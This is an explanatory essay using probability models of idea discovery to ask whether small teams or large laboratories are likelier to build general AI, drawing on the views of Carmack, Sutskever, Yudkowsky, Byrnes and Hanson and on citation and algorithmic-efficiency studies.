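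Real loners differ in ability, which helps them as a group. Schulte-Geers and Waggoner study balls thrown into bins with unequal probabilities, and give upper and lower limits for the average number of throws before some bin holds k balls. Both limits depend on the bins only through the sum of the kth powers of their probabilities, and they differ by a factor of about four at most when k is two or more. If the bins are loners and the balls are ideas, a loner who finds ideas three times as fast as the rest counts for about nine ordinary loners when two ideas are missing and about 81 when four are, as long as nobody is likely to have finished yet. A crowd of separate researchers with a few exceptional members is therefore a stronger rival than its average idea rate suggests, and the exceptional members are the ones likely to win.

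Sharing can have the same effect as exceptional ability. Suppose a thousand equally able people are searching separately for four key ideas. Any particular ten of them have a 1% chance of including the winner. If those ten agree to pool whatever they find, and the other 990 carry on as before, their chance rises to slightly more than half.

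## What changes when ideas are specific, ordered or unequally hard

In the any-k model, any new idea brings a team one step closer to building the system, but a real project probably needs particular ideas. If a system needs a way to remember and a way to plan, two good ideas about memory won't complete it.

In the *specific-ideas model*, a project needs k particular ideas and every researcher searches for all of them at once. One researcher finds idea i at a rate of λi per year, so a team of N has found it by time T with probability 1 − e^(−λi N T). If the searches are independent, the chance of having all k ideas is the product of these probabilities:

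P = Π (i = 1 to k) (1 − e^(−λi N T))

Suppose each rate is 0.1 per year and the deadline is one year. A team of ten is then 6.6 times as likely as a lone researcher to find any particular idea, just as when only one was needed. Each additional idea multiplies this advantage by another 6.6, so the team is 44 times as likely to find everything when the project needs two ideas, 293 times for three and about 12,900 times for five. As the chance of finding each idea approaches zero, each factor approaches ten, so the limit is Nᵏ, as before. Unequal rates don't change the limit, because every λi cancels in the ratio of the team's chance to the lone researcher's.

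### Waiting for the last idea

In a race without a deadline, the larger team's advantage grows more slowly than in the any-k model. The table assumes all ideas are equally hard.

| Specific ideas needed (k) | Chance that a team twice as large finishes first | Odds in favour of a team of ten against a loner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 10 to 1 |
| 2 | 73.3% | 38 to 1 |
| 3 | 77.4% | 110 to 1 |
| 5 | 82.3% | 660 to 1 |
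| 10 | 88.2% | 19,000 to 1 |

In the any-k model, the team of ten had odds of 1,750 to 1 when five ideas were missing. The difference between needing specific ideas and needing any k is small for two ideas and grows as more are needed. If a hundred specific ideas were missing, a team half the size of its rival would win about one race in 54, whereas in the any-k model it would win fewer than one in a million.

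When a project needs specific ideas, the waits get longer as fewer ideas remain. Take a lone researcher who needs ten specific ideas and finds each at a rate of 0.1 per year. At first, any of the ten would be progress, so she waits only a year on average. Once she has nine, only the last one will help, and she waits ten years on average. The whole project takes her 29 years on average, so the last idea accounts for about a third of the time. It also accounts for nearly two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Good and bad luck therefore cancel out less than in the any-k model, where all ten waits are equally long on average.

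Mathematicians call this the *coupon collector's problem*. A collector buys boxes of cereal, each containing one of n different coupons, until she has the full set. The last few coupons take a long time to find because by then most boxes contain one she already has. In *The Slowest Coupon Collector's Problem*, Krityakierne and Thatanipanonda (2022) extended the problem to several players racing to complete the set, and calculated each player's chance of finishing first or last.

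A lead helps less when teams need specific ideas. Suppose two equally fast teams need five ideas and one of them already has four. The leader wins 31 times in 32 in the any-k model, but only five times in six in the specific-ideas model. In the specific-ideas model, the leader needs one more discovery and its rival needs five. Each of these six discoveries is equally likely to come last, and the leader loses only if its own does.

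Very late finishes are also more common than very early ones. *On Conjectures concerning the Labeled Coupon Collector Problem* (2025) notes that, as the set grows, the probability of finishing much earlier than average shrinks much faster than the probability of finishing much later. The lone researcher with ten ideas to find has a 7% chance of finishing at least 20 years later than her average, and a 0.7% chance of finishing at least 20 years earlier. A large team can be delayed in the same way, and a smaller rival is most likely to overtake it when this happens.

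However, the model assumes that researchers gain nothing from having fewer ideas left to look for. Once a team has found nine of ten ideas, its members could spend all their time on the tenth. In an essay on returns to research, part of a series he began in 2014, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt considers a similar case, in which researchers work on many problems in parallel and each solution frees effort for the rest. If the ideas are equally hard and researchers can redirect all their effort, a team's rate of discovery stays constant and the odds are again the same as in the any-k case.

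Cotton-Barratt doubts that fields of research usually work like this, since further work tends to raise new questions as well as answer old ones. A single project with a fixed list of missing ideas may be different. But a specialist in memory may be little help with planning, and it isn't always obvious which idea is missing. Most teams probably fall between the two models, which for a team of ten that needs five ideas means odds between 660 and 1,750 to one.

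### Ideas that depend on other ideas

Some ideas only become possible after others. In *Adding cooks to the broth*, Sandberg considers a third idea that requires one of two earlier ones, so the wait for it can begin when the first of those arrives. If the earlier ideas have rates λ and μ, the wait for the first one is exponential with rate λ + μ, as with the red and green bulbs.

He also considers a third idea that requires both of the earlier ones. The wait for the second of them to arrive is no longer exponential. Its probability density, which measures how likely it is to end at around time t, is

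λe^(−λt) + μe^(−μt) − (λ + μ)e^(−(λ+μ)t)

The density is zero at the start, because two separate discoveries can't both arrive at once.

If all three rates are 0.1 per year, a lone researcher takes an average of 5 years to find either of the two earlier ideas and 15 years to find both. The third idea takes another 10 years on average in either case. The table compares these two projects with one that needs three ideas in any order and one that needs them in a fixed order.

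| What the project needs | Lone researcher's average time | Odds that a team of ten finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| Idea 3, which requires idea 1 or idea 2 | 15 years | 38 to 1 |
| Ideas 1, 2 and 3 in any order | 18 years | 110 to 1 |
| Idea 3, which requires ideas 1 and 2 | 25 years | 132 to 1 |
| Ideas 1, 2 and 3 in a fixed order | 30 years | 152 to 1 |

The first project has three ideas but gives the same odds as a project that needs two, because either route to the third idea will do and so two discoveries are enough. Under a short deadline, the limit on the team's advantage is also N² for this project, and N³ for the other three. The exponent is the smallest number of discoveries that can complete the project, so alternative routes change it only if one of them is shorter.

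Three ideas can arrive in six orders, and a project that needs them in a fixed order can use only one. This requirement divides each side's chance of meeting a short deadline by about six, so the ratio between their chances stays the same.

A strict order helps the larger team in the race. The waits for ideas follow one another instead of overlapping, so the total time is the sum of more waits, and good and bad luck average out more. When the ideas are equally hard, the race is identical to the any-k race, so the last row shows the same 152 to 1. This result depends on ten people working on one idea ten times as effectively as one person can. If extra people helped only by working on different ideas, a strict order would remove most of the larger team's advantage.

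In these small trees of ideas, the team remains a clear favourite even when ideas depend strongly on one another. Sandberg suggests simulating more complicated trees, because their formulas soon become impossible to write out.

### When one idea is much harder than the rest

Unequal difficulty matters more. Suppose a project needs five specific ideas, in any order, and a team of ten competes with a lone researcher. If all five ideas are equally hard, the odds are 660 to 1 that the team finishes first. If one idea is ten times as hard as each of the other four, the odds fall to 24 to 1. If it is a hundred times as hard, they fall to just above 10 to 1, which are the odds when only one idea is missing.

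When one of the five ideas is much harder than the rest, either side has usually had the other four for years by the time it finds that one. The race is then almost entirely a search for the hardest idea, so the loner's chance of winning is close to her share of the researchers. Cotton-Barratt points out in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* that one part of a research question may carry "essentially all of the difficulty", so that progress on the other parts helps very little. Anyone using the race odds should therefore count only the ideas that are about as hard as the hardest one.

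With a deadline, the easier of two hard ideas still matters, because there may not be time to find even that one. Suppose a lone researcher would need a thousand years on average to find one idea and a million years to find another. A team of ten is about 96 times as likely as she is to find both within ten years, close to the limit of 100. In a race that continues until someone finds both, the team's odds are only about 10 to 1, because both sides will probably have found the easier idea long before either finds the harder one.

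Biologists use a similar model for the evolution of intelligent life. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, describes how the physicist Brandon Carter treated evolution as a sequence of a few very unlikely steps, with the remaining steps fast enough to ignore. The deadline is the end of the planet's habitable period, and each hard step would typically take longer than that whole period. On the rare planets where all the hard steps happen in time, they tend to be evenly spaced, whatever their individual probabilities, provided all are small.

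Watson notes that the model can apply to any unlikely sequence. If a small team completed a project that needed three hard ideas, despite being very unlikely to succeed, the ideas would tend to have arrived about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way to the deadline. The team's progress would look steady even if one idea had been a thousand times as hard as another. The dates of past discoveries are therefore weak evidence about which were hard.

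Someone estimating how unequal the missing ideas are, without knowing even the order of magnitude of their difficulty, might use a *log-uniform distribution*, which gives every tenfold range of difficulty the same probability. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) uses this distribution for evolutionary steps such as the origin of life and the origin of complex cells, each with its own unknown rate.

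Suppose the difficulties of five missing ideas vary independently in this way over six orders of magnitude, so that the hardest possible idea is a million times as hard as the easiest. On average, fewer than two of the five would be at least a tenth as hard as the hardest, counting the hardest itself. In 40% of cases, the hardest would be more than ten times as hard as any other. Counting five missing ideas could therefore easily overstate the large team's advantage. Six orders of magnitude may be too wide for research problems that people already think are worth working on, and a narrower range would leave more ideas of similar difficulty.

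### When nobody knows how hard the project is

The difficulties of different ideas may also be linked. If general AI is harder than people expect, all the missing ideas may be hard to find.

In the any-k model, suppose three ideas are needed, a team of ten competes against one person, and the project is equally likely to be hard (λT = 0.1) or easy (λT = 5). In the hard case, which is the one from the basic model, the team has an 8% chance of success, 519 times the loner's. In the easy case, the team is almost certain to succeed, but the loner's chance is 88%. Averaging the two cases gives the team a 54% chance and the loner a 44% chance.

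The team still has a huge advantage if the project is hard, but this barely affects the averages because both sides would then probably fail. Most of each side's chance of success comes from the possibility that the project is easy, in which case one person may be enough. Sandberg guessed that the advantage survives small correlations between ideas, but here the correlation is large.

Difficulty shared by all competitors still does not affect the odds of winning the race, just as when only one idea was missing. The team's odds of finishing first are 152 to 1 whether the project is easy or hard. Shared difficulty does not affect the odds in the specific-ideas model either.

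Uncertainty about difficulty can be large. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will begin to transform the world. Cotton-Barratt roughly defines not knowing a problem's order of magnitude as giving no tenfold range of difficulty more than a 30% chance of containing the true value. He treats difficulty as a fixed amount of resources that solves the problem once spent.

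A team of ten puts in ten times as much effort by the deadline as one person. It succeeds where she fails only if the difficulty lies between those two amounts of effort, so on Cotton-Barratt's definition its chance is at most 30 percentage points higher than hers. With a log-uniform distribution over six orders of magnitude, the gap would be about 17 points wherever the two amounts fall within those six orders. Yet the team would win every race in his simplified model, which leaves out luck, because whoever works faster reaches the required total first.

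After a failure, Cotton-Barratt removes the levels of difficulty that past effort has ruled out and rescales the probabilities of the rest. In the example with two cases, a team of ten that reaches the deadline without success can be almost certain that the project is hard, so the ratios calculated for hard projects become relevant again. If many researchers have worked for a long time without success, that is therefore a reason to expect big teams to have a larger advantage under the next deadline, provided several ideas are still missing.

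It matters whether ideas tend to be hard together or vary separately in difficulty. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy includes a model in which general AI requires several achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. He treats these difficulties as independent and multiplies the chances of success. Under this assumption, two achievements coming easily is no reason to expect that a third will. Davidson calls the assumption "fairly unrealistic", but says it only has to hold approximately for two of the achievements.

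To compare the two kinds of uncertainty, take three specific ideas and let λT for each be either 0.1 or 5, with even odds.

| How the difficulties vary | Team of ten's chance by the deadline | Loner's chance by the deadline | Team's odds of finishing first in a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three hard or all three easy | 63% | 49% | 110 to 1 |
| Each hard or easy separately | 54% | 16% | 22 to 1 |

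The team's advantage under the deadline is bigger when the ideas' difficulties are independent than when they are shared, because all three ideas are then easy only one time in eight and the loner rarely succeeds otherwise. Its advantage in the race is smaller, because often only one idea is hard. Evidence that the missing ideas share a common difficulty should therefore lower an estimate of the team's advantage under a deadline and raise the estimate for a race.

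All this assumes that both sides face the same difficulty, which may not be true if they take different approaches. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who can spend resources to develop new approaches. Each approach may be sound or hopeless, and the problem may be easy or hard. When an approach fails, the researcher can't tell whether the approach was bad or the problem is hard. Wu finds that the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. A researcher who knew how hard the problem was would have no reason to go back.

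When two sides choose different approaches, the chance that an approach is unsound affects who wins. Suppose a team of ten and a lone researcher each commit to a different approach, and each approach has an independent 50% chance of being sound. A quarter of the time, only the lone researcher's approach can work, and she wins however large the team is. In another quarter of cases, neither side can finish. She therefore wins about a third of the races that anyone wins, even if the project needs three ideas. A large team can protect itself by splitting its members between approaches. If five of the ten worked on a second approach with the same chance of being sound, her share of those wins would fall to about one in six.

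## Two rival views: a small team is enough, or no team gets far ahead

People who expect a small team to win often do so because they believe the large ones have picked a wrong or incomplete approach. Several well-known people in AI believe this, and two of them have founded companies to act on it. The economist Robin Hanson also objects to the model, but because he doubts that any team, large or small, will get far ahead of everyone else.

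### A few deep insights

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long held that general AI depends on a few deep insights and is more likely to come from a small group than from a large industry. In his typical scenario, a small team's system goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or months, using very little computing power.

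Yudkowsky's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that the laboratory DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. DeepMind's earlier program had learned partly from records of human games. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind discarded what Yudkowsky called "the mighty human edifice of Go knowledge". The program started with only the rules and became stronger than its predecessor by playing against itself. If general AI works the same way, researchers don't have to find thousands of pieces of knowledge themselves, because one good learning method will find them. The number of missing ideas, k, could then be small even if the finished system knew an enormous amount.

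This is reasonable evidence that k might be small, but poor evidence for small teams, because DeepMind was one of the largest AI laboratories in the world and belonged to Google.

John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, discusses his start-up Keen Technologies in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*. He estimates that "a half-dozen more insights" separate today's AI from the equivalent of a living creature's mind. He expects the finished program to be short enough for one person to write, with a few tens of thousands of lines of code, compared with 20 to 30 million for the Chrome browser. His main reason is that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, of which he estimates about 40 megabytes describe the brain.

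The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a similar argument in 2025. About 25,000 genes specify the whole human body, including the brain, yet people have used that brain, without any redesign, to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that large language models lack it. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how the cortex works and no simulation that can do what it does, so he thinks at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

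A short program can still be very hard to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce those 40 megabytes. Carmack notes that the core code of GPT-3, an earlier language model, is only thousands of lines long, but those lines draw on decades of research by other people. One person could type them out in a few weeks, but that is little evidence that one person could have discovered them.

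A small team is also unlikely to win if half a dozen ideas are needed. If each side has to find all six for itself and every researcher is equally able, a lone researcher has about a 1 in 5,700 chance of beating a team of ten. Against a rival a hundred times larger, such as a laboratory of 600 competing with a team of six, the smaller side's chance is about 1 in 2.4 billion. Anyone who agrees with Carmack about the number of insights and still expects a small team to win must therefore reject some other part of the model.

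Carmack doesn't expect to build a powerful system first. He told Dallas Innovates that it would be "incredibly hubristic" to feel confident of beating OpenAI, DeepMind and the Chinese laboratories. He told his investors only that he had a non-negligible chance of working out some of the important things. He can imagine finding "two super-clever things" and then joining forces with somebody else, which in the model is a merger of two pools.

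### Searching where the large laboratories don't

Carmack stays independent because of what he calls "groupthink" among the major players. He noticed that when OpenAI released an image generator, Google and then Facebook soon released their own. He says the researchers have similar backgrounds and all work in the same direction. He compares himself to one of the random starting points that machine-learning researchers use when they don't know where in a large space the best solution lies. Some of his candidate ideas come from papers of the 1970s, 80s and 90s, when computers were too slow to test them properly.

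Ilya Sutskever has a similar complaint. He co-founded OpenAI, served as its chief scientist and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In the November 2025 podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that the years from 2012 to 2020 had been an "age of research" and the next five an "age of scaling", in which companies improved their models mainly by adding data and computing power. He said scaling worked so reliably that everyone did it, which left "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He thinks another age of research has begun.

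If Carmack and Sutskever are right, headcount overstates how many people are looking for the missing ideas. If only ten of a laboratory's thousand researchers are looking in the right place, an outside team of ten who are all looking there has an even chance of finding the ideas first, however many are missing.

The small outside team has the advantage only if the laboratory neglects the right approach almost completely. If 5% of the laboratory's researchers are working on it, they outnumber the outside team by five to one. The outsiders then win 17% of the time if one idea is missing, but only 3.5% if three are and 0.5% if six are. A laboratory can also move people to an unusual approach once it starts to look promising.

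Sutskever's second reason for thinking that a smaller company can compete is that testing a new idea takes relatively little computing power. AlexNet, the image-recognition system he co-created in 2012, ran on two graphics processors. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that today's language models use, needed at most 64 of the processors available in 2017. He adds that large companies use much of their computing power to serve customers and split the rest between many projects, so their advantage in research is smaller than their budgets suggest.

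Patel pressed him on both points. Public estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments at $5–6 billion a year, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised in total by then. The transformer also became the standard design gradually, as other researchers saw it keep working at larger scales, and Sutskever agreed that it happened this way. So a small team may find a key idea with little computing power but still need a great deal to tell it apart from fifty other ideas that work only in small tests.

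Three days after the interview appeared, Sutskever qualified his remarks on X. He wrote that scaling current technology would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). On this view, the large laboratories have good reason to carry on as they are, and k is at least one.

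Byrnes went further, arguing in 2025 that language models would never reach superintelligence, however much companies scaled them up, and that in the search for a better kind of AI they would remain a research aid comparable to Google or a programming library. His example of a simple answer that stayed hidden for a long time was causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found an elegant framework. His case for small teams depends on language models remaining only a research aid, because if they can do the research themselves, the companies that own them can set a great many of them to work on the missing ideas.

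### One researcher worth hundreds

A small team can also win if its members are much better than everyone else. In the model, a person who finds ideas a thousand times as fast as other people is as likely to win as a laboratory of a thousand.

Carmack talks about having "a couple percent chance" of success. For one person racing against that laboratory to have a 2% chance, she has to be worth about 20 of its researchers if one idea is missing, about 90 if two are missing, and about 290 if six are. Someone worth 20 researchers would be outstanding, but someone worth the 290 needed for Carmack's half-dozen ideas has no obvious precedent.

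The large laboratories also try to hire such people. Carmack recalls that OpenAI's Sam Altman invited him to a conference that turned out to be a job pitch, and that Greg Brockman and Sutskever were there to help persuade him. Sutskever told Patel that Meta had tried to buy SSI. Sutskever refused, but his co-founder, then the chief executive, left for Meta. Large differences in talent help small teams only to the extent that the most gifted people turn down such offers.

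### When only the last idea is missing

Nick Bostrom does not rule out a lone hacker because decades of published research may already have supplied most of the ideas, leaving one person to add only the last. This argument does not assume that the hacker is a genius or has found a neglected approach. Each published idea lowers k, the number of ideas still needed, for everyone, so a field that needed fifty ideas in all might still end with a race to find one.

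Suppose a field has 10,000 equally able researchers, with 1,000 in the largest laboratory and the rest in 900 separate teams of ten. If one idea is missing, the laboratory has a 10% chance of finding it first, and the small teams together have a 90% chance. If two are missing and nobody publishes the first one they find, the laboratory's chance of being first to have both rises to 81%. Bostrom's scenario therefore requires all but one of the ideas to be public. Even then, any particular small team has only a 1 in 1,000 chance.

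Byrnes's scenario partly fits this view. He thinks that researchers who test small models and publish the results are doing most of the work towards a new kind of AI, which will look irrelevant for a long time. Once this AI does something impressive, he expects that at most about 30 more person-years of research will turn it into superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario which assumes that language models lead to superintelligence, puts the research needed over the same period at millions of person-years. Byrnes also guesses that the graphics processor from one gaming computer would be enough to train a system as capable as a person. If so, tens of thousands of groups could build one.

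By the model's product rule, ten people would need three years for those 30 person-years and a thousand people would need 11 days. Eleven days is unrealistically short for real researchers, but a large laboratory that took even a few months could overtake a small team that had started well before it. So the small team would keep its lead only if others did not notice, or did not believe, that the new approach worked. Byrnes expects the approach to stay obscure until very late. He thinks the whole stretch would take no more than about two years and could even happen within a single training run.

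One objection is that if such a powerful approach existed, somebody would already have found it, given how much money is at stake. Byrnes concedes that valuable inventions rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, but neither of these had thousands of well-paid people looking for it beforehand.

### Keen and SSI

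Keen Technologies has stayed small. Carmack raised $20 million in 2022 and said that he didn't want to spend it quickly. He has since partnered with the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton, aiming to show "signs of life" of general AI by 2030, according to Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack’s Keen Technologies Partners To Speed Development of Artificial General Intelligence*. The blog post *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots* puts his research team at six people. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes a robot he presented at a conference in 2025, which plays a real Atari console with a camera and a mechanical joystick. He wants to study how a machine can learn amid the delays and mess of the physical world, which simulated games leave out. This work is far from a finished system, but it fits his plan to work out the missing insights before he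 spends money on scale.

SSI is small only in headcount. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that the company had over 50 employees and had raised $7 billion, or up to $140 million per employee. About $5 billion of that came from the chipmaker Nvidia. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that SSI had gained access to that computing platform a month earlier. If SSI does finish first, it will show that a small team with a lot of money can win, which is little evidence that a lone hacker could.

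One of SSI's investors said in August that the company's first language model was days away. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, found that as of 26 November SSI had released no model, product, paper or demonstration in the 29 months since its founding. FutureSearch gives a 3% chance that SSI will release or announce anything in 2026, and a 40% chance that it will still have put out nothing by the end of 2028. This silence is weak evidence about SSI's progress, because a company that intends to go straight to superintelligence and keep its ideas secret on the way would look much the same from outside whether it had found five of six needed ideas or none.

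### Many small pieces

Hanson and Yudkowsky have argued about this since 2008. Hanson uses *lumpiness* to mean how much progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. He thinks that in most fields, including AI so far, most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. He has proposed testing this by looking at how often researchers cite one another's papers.

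Hanson also draws on his nine years as an AI researcher, which ended in the 1990s. He never saw one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another, and getting a lot of details right mattered much more. He regards "intelligence" as just a name for being good at many mental tasks, which the brain manages with a large stock of well-honed parts, or modules. A machine that could do the same would need thousands of good modules. He doubts that a project the size of those that produced nuclear weapons or rockets could improve that many.

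Hanson compares people who expect one project to take over with someone in the year 1000 who has heard that a powerful thing called industry is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry and brandishing it in the town square, but industry actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Hanson thinks that superintelligence likewise "isn't the sort of thing that one project could invent".

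AlphaGo Zero did not change his mind. He compares it to one very large earthquake, which shouldn't much change an estimate of how earthquake sizes vary in general, though he says two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence. The statistical point is sound, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's reason for choosing the example, which is that AlphaGo Zero was a large advance in which a learning method replaced knowledge that people had built up piece by piece.

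Much of the disagreement about k is over whether people have to invent the modules, as Hanson assumes, or the machine will acquire them, as Byrnes expects. Byrnes points out that a person learning to control an unfamiliar robot gets much better within a few hours, without anyone first designing a robot-steering module for her brain. If a machine could learn like that, the finished system would still contain Hanson's thousands of modules, but k would include only the ideas behind the learner.

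Hanson also rejects the model's assumption that a team has nothing useful until it has all the key ideas, even if it has nine of ten. He thinks each improvement is useful as soon as someone makes it, and that the team that made it will usually sell access to it. The buyers build on it, and the seller spends the money on further research. A project that kept its improvements to itself would stop others from building on them, but it would give up that income. To take over the world, it would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined.

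Small ideas can still add up to a sudden jump in capability. Nuclear weapons, which Hanson accepts as a historical exception to his rule, are an example. Many of the improvements that went into the first bomb were modest, and none produced an explosion alone, but together they produced one equal to about 20,000 tons of TNT. General AI seems less like this, since incomplete systems already sell very well, but the last few ideas could still matter far more than the earlier ones.

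### The largest pool of ideas

Even if Hanson is right that a great many ideas are missing, that alone doesn't keep the teams level. In the race, each additional idea needed helps the group with the largest pool of shared ideas, which could be one laboratory or the rest of the field, depending on who shares with whom.

The table uses the same 10,000 researchers as before. It gives the chance that the laboratory of 1,000 has every idea first, if it keeps its own ideas secret and doesn't use anyone else's. The cases differ only in how the other 9,000 people are organised.

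| Key ideas needed (k) | The others work in 900 teams of ten | The others work in nine laboratories of 1,000 | The others pool everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 99% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 10% | 0.09% |

If the others work in small separate teams, the laboratory is almost certain to win when three or more ideas are missing. If they pool their ideas, the laboratory is the smaller team, and its chances fall with every extra idea needed. A large k therefore favours a giant laboratory only in a field where most people don't share their ideas. If most people do share, a large k supports Hanson's view. The right-hand column shows the worst case for the secretive laboratory, which could improve its chances by reading what the others publish.

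If all the teams in a field share every idea, they all have the full set as soon as one of them finds the last idea. No team then has a lead from its ideas, so the one that can build the system fastest finishes first.

Selling access, as Hanson calls it, comes close to pooling ideas. A customer who pays to use a company's model can build on it without learning how it works, which for many purposes is as good as having the idea. But the seller can raise the price, refuse to serve a competitor, or keep its best model for its own research.

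Teams of equal size finish close together when k, the number of missing ideas, is large, even if they share nothing. Suppose two such laboratories each need ten years on average to find every idea. If one idea is missing, the second laboratory finishes ten years after the first on average. The average gap falls to five and a half years with four ideas missing, about 13 months with a hundred, and about six weeks with 10,000. Luck averages out over many small ideas, so neither laboratory gets far ahead. This part of Hanson's view follows from lumpiness alone.

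The argument fails if the laboratories differ in size. A laboratory twice as large as its rival finishes in half the time on average, which puts it five years ahead in this example. A larger k only makes that lead more reliable. Hanson's conclusion that nobody gets far ahead requires either rivals of similar size or ideas that spread between them.

Two of the people who favour small teams partly support him on this last point. Carmack told Dallas Innovates that any of the big companies could copy a rival's results in about two months, since they hire from the same pool of academics. Sutskever told Patel that he expects several very powerful AIs to appear at roughly the same time. He thinks that if one company finds the missing approach, its rivals won't immediately see how it works, but they will know that something different is possible and try to work it out. He expects them to catch up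 after a while, as they have after earlier advances. On that view, SSI would probably have only a temporary lead even if its ideas turn out to be right.

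## How many ideas are missing?

Carmack's half-dozen missing insights and Hanson's thousands of small improvements imply very different odds for the larger team. If one team is twice the size of its rival and they share no ideas with each other, the larger team wins 88% of the time when six ideas are missing and almost always when a thousand are. Pooling ideas gives a team no advantage when only one is missing, so it helps to estimate k, the number of missing ideas, before asking how well real teams pool theirs.

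### What counts as one idea

The transformer can be counted as one idea, a network in which each word of a text can draw directly on the others. It can also be counted as a dozen, because it combines attention, residual connections, layer normalisation and other parts, several of which had appeared in earlier papers.

In the model, two missing pieces count as two ideas only if each takes a long search of its own. Suppose a researcher needs, on average, ten years to find a central insight and then a week for each of nine refinements. She could list ten ideas, and if all ten were equally hard, a team of ten would be favoured over her by about 600,000 to 1. The actual odds are about 12 to 1, because one idea is much harder than the rest.

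An idea also has to be necessary, which is harder to judge. Many advances in AI only make training cheaper, and a company that lacks one can buy more computing power instead. A poorer team may be unable to do this, so k can differ between competitors. If two teams of equal size race and one needs two ideas while the other needs three, the first wins 69% of the time.

### Reading lumpiness from citations

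Hanson's citation test avoids having to decide what counts as an idea. In a 2018 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he reasoned that if a field progresses through a few big advances, a few of its papers should receive an unusually large share of the citations. He expected recent machine learning to look much like other fields, and said that a clear difference could change his mind.

He relied on a finding that citations follow nearly the same pattern across fields. *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008) compared 14 fields, including one branch of computer science. Among papers from 1999, those with 100 citations were about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. But when Radicchi and colleagues divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, all the fields fitted roughly the same lognormal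 curve. On that curve, the most-cited tenth of papers receives about 44% of the citations.

A larger study, *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011), found more variation. It ranked all papers from 184 fields together after the same adjustment. If every field had the same curve, about 10% of each field's papers would be in the top tenth overall. The share ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the materials science of paper and wood. It was below 9% or above 11% in 55 fields, while chance alone would put only about 13 fields outside that range. Leaving out papers that nobody had cited removed much of the difference between fields. Counting citations over three years instead of ten increased the difference, which is a problem for a test of recent machine learning, because recent papers have had little time to be cited. A review, *Science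 of science* (2022), describes a later study that made nearly all fields match, but only by giving each field a second adjustable number, an exponent that changes how unequal its citations are.

There is some indirect evidence that AI is unusual. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) reports that, across the sciences, citations are distributed more unequally among papers that use AI than among papers that don't. The top fifth of papers that use AI receive about 80% of the citations to that group. Hanson did not expect this kind of difference, but these papers apply AI to other subjects, so they are weak evidence of how AI itself advances.

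Even a perfect citation test might not reveal k, because a curve for a whole field can't show how many ideas one machine requires. Nuclear physics is one of the 14 fields, and its curve is ordinary, although Hanson accepts nuclear weapons as an exception to his rule. The comparison is loose, because those papers date from 1990 to 2004, long after the first bomb. Hanson also noted that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size, in which case every field would look alike however lumpy it was. He thought this unlikely, and suggested that data on patent values would be a more direct test.

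### Where the efficiency gains came from

A more direct approach is to take AI systems apart and measure how much each innovation contributed. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which algorithms were responsible.

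They began with a small modern transformer, swapped its components for older versions, and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most of the innovations had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM (the earlier standard design for language models), predicts a 21.7-fold total gain, but the measured total was 7.9-fold.

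Next, they trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest standard and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. They extended this trend to the training runs of 2023 and got the breakdown below. Because the gains multiply, each share is a share of the logarithm of the total gain.

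| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times | 12% |

Together these make training about 3,360 times as efficient. The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from better data, many small innovations that the experiments left out, or errors in the extrapolation.

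On these figures, one change produced nearly three quarters of the progress. But Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this result depends on extrapolating from small experiments to training runs about 100,000 times as large. He agrees that a handful of changes may explain much of the gain, and thinks better data matters too. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, adds another large gain, from the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of a network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues credit this design with doubling efficiency, but Forethought cites later estimates of 7-fold and 20-fold gains, which also grow with scale.

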